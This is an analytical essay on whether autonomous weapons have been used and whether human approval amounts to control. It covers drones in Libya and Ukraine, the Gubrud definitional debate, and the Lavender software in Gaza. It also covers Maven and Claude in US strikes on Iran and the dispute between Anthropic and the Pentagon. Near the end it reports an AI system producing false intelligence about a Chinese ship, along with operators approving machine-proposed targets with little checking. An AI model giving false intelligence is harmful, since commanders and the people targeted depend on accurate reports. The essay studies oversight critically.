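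*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that more technical detail might not have settled the matter. If the Kargu-2 could tell many kinds of target apart, as its maker said, it would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If it only locked onto a target and followed it, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. The commentary also predicted that the first users of autonomous weapons would be actors willing to risk using unreliable ones, rather than rich and cautious states. Bergstrom had assumed the opposite two years earlier when she advised against a treaty without the great powers. The Libyan case slightly favours UNIDIR's view, since one side in a civil war had the drones, though a more advanced military power had supplied them.

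### The KUB-BLA in Ukraine

Less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Kallenborn (2022) wrote in the Bulletin, in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield". They had seen photographs of a crumpled KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition. Drone Wars' *Loitering munitions, the Ukraine war and the drift towards killer robots* (2022) traced the claim to an image posted on Telegram. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, reported that the drone had come down on a Kyiv street without exploding.

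Photographs of a wreck could show only that Russia had used this model. Kallenborn relied for its capabilities on the Dutch peace organisation Pax, which cited a defence magazine, Jane's International Defence Review. The drone could supposedly recognise and classify objects in real time when given an image of a target. Kallenborn was less careful when he told Wired magazine that killer-robot technology "is here, and it's being used". Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* repeated the remark.

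Later that year, Gregory Allen disputed this kind of claim in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He examined two press releases behind Wired's story. One advertised image-recognition software for drones in industry and farming and did not mention the KUB-BLA. According to the other, from the weapon's launch in 2019, its target coordinates were either entered manually or taken from a "payload targeting image". Allen thought this more likely meant that an operator picked the target from the drone's video than that the drone used AI, as many people had assumed. A Russian executive had compared the KUB-BLA to an Israeli drone that works this way. By the Pentagon's definitions, such a weapon is not autonomous, because a person chooses the target.

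Allen added that the manufacturer was promoting the KUB-BLA heavily and had boasted of its use in Ukraine, so it was unlikely to have kept quiet about a working AI targeting system. He also doubted that Russia had enough suitable training data, since an army rarely gets to film its enemy's equipment at close range.

He was answering Wired, not the Bulletin, and did not discuss the report in Jane's, so he did not show that the KUB-BLA lacked an autonomous mode. But even if it had one, nobody had any evidence that Russian soldiers had switched it on. The case for a first use in Ukraine was weaker than the one for Libya, where the UN panel at least had a source.

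### Could anyone tell?

By then Kallenborn had explained why such evidence was so hard to get, both in a second Bulletin article on Libya in June 2021 and in interviews at the time. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," he told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints. The difference is in the software and may be only a setting. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he reduced the Libyan case to one operator's decision whether to use the autonomous mode against people, which an observer on the ground cannot see.

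This creates a problem for any treaty. Inspectors can look for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but Kallenborn wrote in 2025 that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills. He therefore proposed that investigators concentrate on examining weapons after they have been used in an attack. They could recover crashed drones and study their flight logs, images and electronics. Finding no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that a drone had acted autonomously, while finding no specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it could not have. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together, would also suggest autonomy. States found to have broken the rules could face sanctions.

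Kallenborn acknowledged that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that an AI chip does not prove a drone chose its own targets, because a person may still approve each one. His two strongest tests also have exceptions. If a person chooses the coordinates before launch, the drone needs no receiver to strike them. And the Harpy was homing in on radars decades before AI chips existed. The tests would work best on the weapons that worried him most, camera-guided drones that might mistake a civilian for a soldier.

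### Drones in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Allen predicted in 2022 that a long war would bring more jamming, which would push Russia towards autonomy because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. The best-documented examples since then are Ukrainian. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Ukrainian drones were using machine vision to guide themselves over the last few hundred metres of an attack. The shortage of data that Allen described has also eased. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that an AI company will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war.

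Most of these drones still depend on people. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify a target or to adapt them to new conditions. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that each function was available, but that no weapon yet combined them all. One developer, however, told the outlet that both sides had the full capability but seldom used it.

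In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, tested drones that detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously. Systems from six of the seven companies passed and were recommended for purchase, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). The test assessed what the drones can do, and the army decides separately whether an operator must approve each target.

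In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were regularly using drone-swarm software from a company called Swarmer. Analysts cited by The Decoder saw this as the first consistent use of swarms in combat. One officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator sets a target zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the video and can abort the mission, while the drones decide among themselves which will attack and when. A typical swarm has three drones, but Swarmer had tested 25 together and was preparing to test 100.

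These drones communicate and adjust to one another, so they come close to Verbruggen's definition as well as Kallenborn's. Kallenborn correctly predicted that the technology would soon reach ordinary army units. The swarms are tiny, though, and an operator can send them a message only once a minute, so Verbruggen was right about the obstacles. Nothing in Ukraine supports the comparison with Nagasaki, which would require a swarm 13,000 times the usual size with nobody choosing its targets.

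The strongest claim that a machine has killed people on its own came in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar. He said soldiers launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode", in which the drones had no link to an operator and attacked whatever they found. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The test was apparently a one-off. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, though officials were talking with companies about whether to relax the rule.

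This is better evidence than there was for Libya or the KUB-BLA, because a named person says that soldiers deliberately used the autonomous mode. But it comes from one man who sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. There was no video of the strikes, and the area was heavily contested, so something else could have killed the soldiers who died.

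If the account is true, it strongly supports what Kallenborn argued in June 2021, because an attack in one of the most closely watched wars in history stayed unknown to the public for about two years, until someone in the industry disclosed it. Kallenborn's later proposal does not solve this problem, since investigators will examine wreckage for signs of autonomy only if they already have reason to suspect it.

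## Whether human approval amounts to control

A human operator still chooses or approves the target for most drones in Ukraine, which would make them semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. Gubrud (2015) argued in the Bulletin that this category is false because, once a person has "selected" the target, such a weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets just as an autonomous one does. The US directive does not state whether the operator must specify the target by name, place, type or behaviour, and Gubrud suspected that the answers would grow more permissive as the technology improved.

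### The anti-ship missile

His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. In a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human decision maker.

As such a missile nears an unknown ship, Gubrud wrote, an antenna collects radar signals and a lens projects infrared light onto a sensor. These signals vary with the angle of view, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. The onboard computers compare them with a database and score how well the ship matches the target. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. Engineers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Every usable setting therefore leaves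 some chance of hitting the wrong ship, and Gubrud concluded that the missile is making a lethal decision under uncertainty.

That chance depends partly on how many other ships the missile might meet. If the crew knows that an enemy cruiser is alone in the area, their choice almost entirely determines which ship the missile hits. In a busy strait, the outcome depends much more on the score.

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz disagreed with Gubrud. That February, their paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) had pointed out that a person controlled any use of weapons by the drones of the day. After several exchanges with Gubrud, they suggested defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They preferred not to call anything the weapon does a "decision", because the word raised murky questions about machine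 intelligence and free will. They also argued that if the Wren, a Nazi-era torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers, was autonomous, then autonomous weapons were decades old and the whole debate was unnecessary.

Gubrud answered that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. He thought it was common sense that machines make decisions, and said the fuss was about future weapons. He would call any weapon autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human intervention. A treaty could then list the autonomous weapons it allowed, such as defences against incoming missiles, and ban weapons that hunt for targets, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile.

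Gubrud never proposed banning everything that fits his definition, though the Wren is a good argument against doing so. His approach moves the dispute from the definition to the list of exceptions, and he accepted that settling that list would take "old-fashioned horse trading". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) raises a different objection, that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law of distinction does not contain. This fairly answers anyone who demands certainty, since human captains do not have it either. But Gubrud's complaint was also about who decides, and greater accuracy does not address that.

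He also worried that armies could easily modify weapons that need only a "Go" from a person to work without it. Even if the signal is still required, he wrote, control is not meaningful "if operators just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability".

### Why people approve what machines propose

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, described how the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian passenger jet in 1988. In her account, the ship's Aegis system identified the jet as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly because its interface was complicated. In 2003, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defences twice fired on friendly forces. Kania attributed these mistakes to naive trust and poor preparation.

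Psychologists call this tendency to over-rely on a computer's recommendations automation bias. Kania's counterexample was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the system showed. He could check the machine's output against his own knowledge, but an officer looking at one name on a long list may not be able to.

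Bode and Huelss (2017) gave an institutional reason to expect less human control. Armies have what Bode and Huelss call procedural norms, which are standards for doing a job efficiently. A weapon that reacts faster without a person meets those standards better, so officers have an incentive to remove the person. Once this practice is common, it changes what people regard as appropriate, before any law settles the matter. Their main example was the American drone programme, in which a convenient weapon became the preferred one.

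Bode and Huelss also showed how a government can change which weapons count as autonomous by redefining the word. In August 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for aircraft able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No such aircraft existed yet. The ministry called a machine that responds to its sensors by following preset rules "automated". Britain could therefore promise not to develop armed autonomous aircraft while remaining free to develop much of what others call autonomy. It also promised that its weapons would always be under human control, by which it meant that a person would help set "appropriate parameters". Bode and Huelss asked whether a programmer writing the algorithm would count as such control.

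Militaries do not always move in this direction. Gubrud mentions that in 2005, amid doubts about reliability, controllability and legality, the US military cancelled a small cruise missile designed to loiter over a battlefield looking for targets. But because the Geneva talks have produced no binding rule, each army still largely sets its own standard.

### What officers, soldiers and the public think

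In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) tested what future American commanders would accept. That October he surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, randomly assigning them to five groups. Four groups read about an AI system used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario without these details. The officers rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

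Compared with the baseline group, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight was also 18.3 per cent lower. But support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent higher, and the officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggested that the officers expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and that they might feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they did not like.

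The officers were a convenience sample, not a representative one, and they were rating imaginary systems. Their ratings do not show that they would approve a particular strike on advice they distrusted. Distrust may even improve control, because a sceptical officer has a reason to check the advice, though this helps little if the officer has no time to do so.

The Bulletin's other survey evidence concerns unmanned vehicles, most of which have remote human pilots. For *Why Americans Love Drones*, Macdonald and Schneider (2016) surveyed more than 2,000 US residents in November 2015. On average, respondents were twice as likely to support unmanned air strikes as manned ones, and more than three times as likely when the targets were Iranian nuclear facilities. Over 60 per cent wrongly thought that weather limited drones no more than manned aircraft, and that drones were more likely to survive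 in dangerous airspace. Serving members of the military were less keen on unmanned vehicles than the public was.

The same two researchers also surveyed the American troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and concluded in War on the Rocks that these troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft. A rebuttal in the same publication cited Air Force data showing that such troops had often chosen drones in combat, even when they had other options. Both can be true, because these troops, like Lushenko's officers, may use a machine without much trusting it.

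### Targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, this question arose over software that proposes whom or what to bomb. The Bulletin seems to have published little about such software. None of the dozens of headlines its site listed under "autonomous weapon" in September 2025 were about Israeli targeting software. Lushenko briefly mentions Gaza among the places where armies had recently used lethal autonomous weapons, but the best-known Israeli systems are not weapons of that kind, because a person formally decides on each attack.

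According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. The main account of Lavender, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender reportedly uses mass surveillance to give every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant, and another program, "Where's Daddy?", then alerts soldiers when a marked person has returned home.

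Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that such software turns judgements that depend on context into numerical thresholds. Lavender's score raises the same problem as the missile's. Somebody must choose a cut-off to turn the score into a list of targets, and a lower cut-off will generally add both militants and non-militants.

The most serious allegation, according to the summary in the socialist magazine Tempest, is that the army authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without evaluating its choices for themselves. One officer told +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would not reveal that the software had marked a man with no connection to Hamas.

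Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes +972's statement that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. +972 had shared its material with The Guardian, which reported that the system had identified 37,000 targets. If the error rate applied to all of them, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. If each approval took 20 seconds, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

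These sums are only illustrative. The error rate and the total may not refer to the same list, since the number of people marked depends on the cut-off. An "error" could be someone with a loose connection to an armed group or someone with none. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the figure of 3,700 leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people whom Lavender had marked correctly.

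The Israeli military said that +972 had exaggerated the tools' role and impact. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to reconcile the two accounts. Both accounts place a person between the software and the bomb, but they differ on how much that person did. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of the individual decisions, which supports Gubrud's 2015 suggestion that armies keep an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it.

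In the latest argument in +972, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) contends that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, human approval protected the people ordering the strikes more than the people under them. Daniel's argument interprets motives as well as software, and it depends on the checks having been as thin as the anonymous officers said.

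### Commercial models and the Iran war

The United States used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform powered by the software company Palantir, in the large-scale strikes on Iran that it began at the end of February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. This doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners could have prepared targets beforehand. But former officials told O'Connor that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

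Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's commercial general-purpose language model, for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Using a language model can make checking harder. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, points out that if a model bases its conclusion on thousands of data points, no person can sift through them all to see whether it was wrong.

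A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab reportedly killed more than 150 children. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But Quartz reported in the aftermath that nobody outside the Pentagon knew whether AI had contributed to the error, so the case is not yet evidence about targeting software.

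False intelligence can also mislead a commander well before anyone proposes a target, so a person can keep the final decision and still base it on something untrue. In September CNN reported that AI had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the Iran war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, considered the incident a near-miss between nuclear powers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, used it to illustrate the limits of relying on a human in the loop.

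By the time of the strikes, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already disputing the terms of military use. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human involvement. On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using its products, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A federal judge later ruled for Anthropic and called the government's conduct retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. But in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI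 work had left Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

The exception for weapons mattered in practice because "lawful" does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not generally require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. But Anthropic's exception would not have prevented the reported uses in Iran, where people still approved the strikes. The exception relies on much the same distinction that Gubrud thought would not hold.

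Peter Asaro, who has long supported a ban on autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that if humans decide which targets on a list to bomb, that is the level of supervision campaigners have sought. He added that how far those humans examine whether each target is valid or lawful is a separate question.

### From "meaningful" to "mindful"

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the Bulletin in April, Holland Michel (2026) proposed replacing "meaningful human control", the disputed standard in the Geneva talks, with "mindful" control. He thought "meaningful" was too vague. Supporters of a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others might count an engineer who coded part of the weapon's targeting during development. He also thought it was too passive, since an army could have a responsible chain of command and a kill switch that nobody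 ever touches.

A mindful operator would be undistracted and actively thinking about the decision. They would also notice their own tiredness, bias or lack of information, an ability called metacognition. Holland Michel cited research suggesting that heavy use of AI weakens this ability. One remedy is an interface that forces operators to think, for example by not accepting an approval until they have confirmed from other sources that no civilians are near the target. After a harmful strike, investigators could ask whether the operator had been attentive or had trusted the AI uncritically. He applied the idea of a mindful operator to all military AI, so it would cover software such as Lavender, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover.

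He called mindfulness more precise and measurable than meaningfulness. A state of mind is difficult to observe, so mindfulness itself is hardly more precise or measurable, but the compulsory check can be verified. An inspector could establish whether the software required a second source and how long the operator took.

Winston Lake, a reader who commented on the article, objected that armies would bypass the principle for operational expediency or tactical advantage. Some evidence supports this. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that about two weeks into any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding more. The official also thought that the Pentagon, in the rush to deploy AI, might not have taken steps to keep users' judgement sharp.

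Proper checking is sometimes possible even at high speed, though. If each check took ten minutes, the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would have needed about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large military can provide. Harder checks would take longer, and some targets would escape in the meantime. A warship under missile attack does not have ten minutes, so "mindful" control would need an exemption for such defences, as would Gubrud's treaty. An army that skips the check on a list of buildings or of people at home usually does so by choice.
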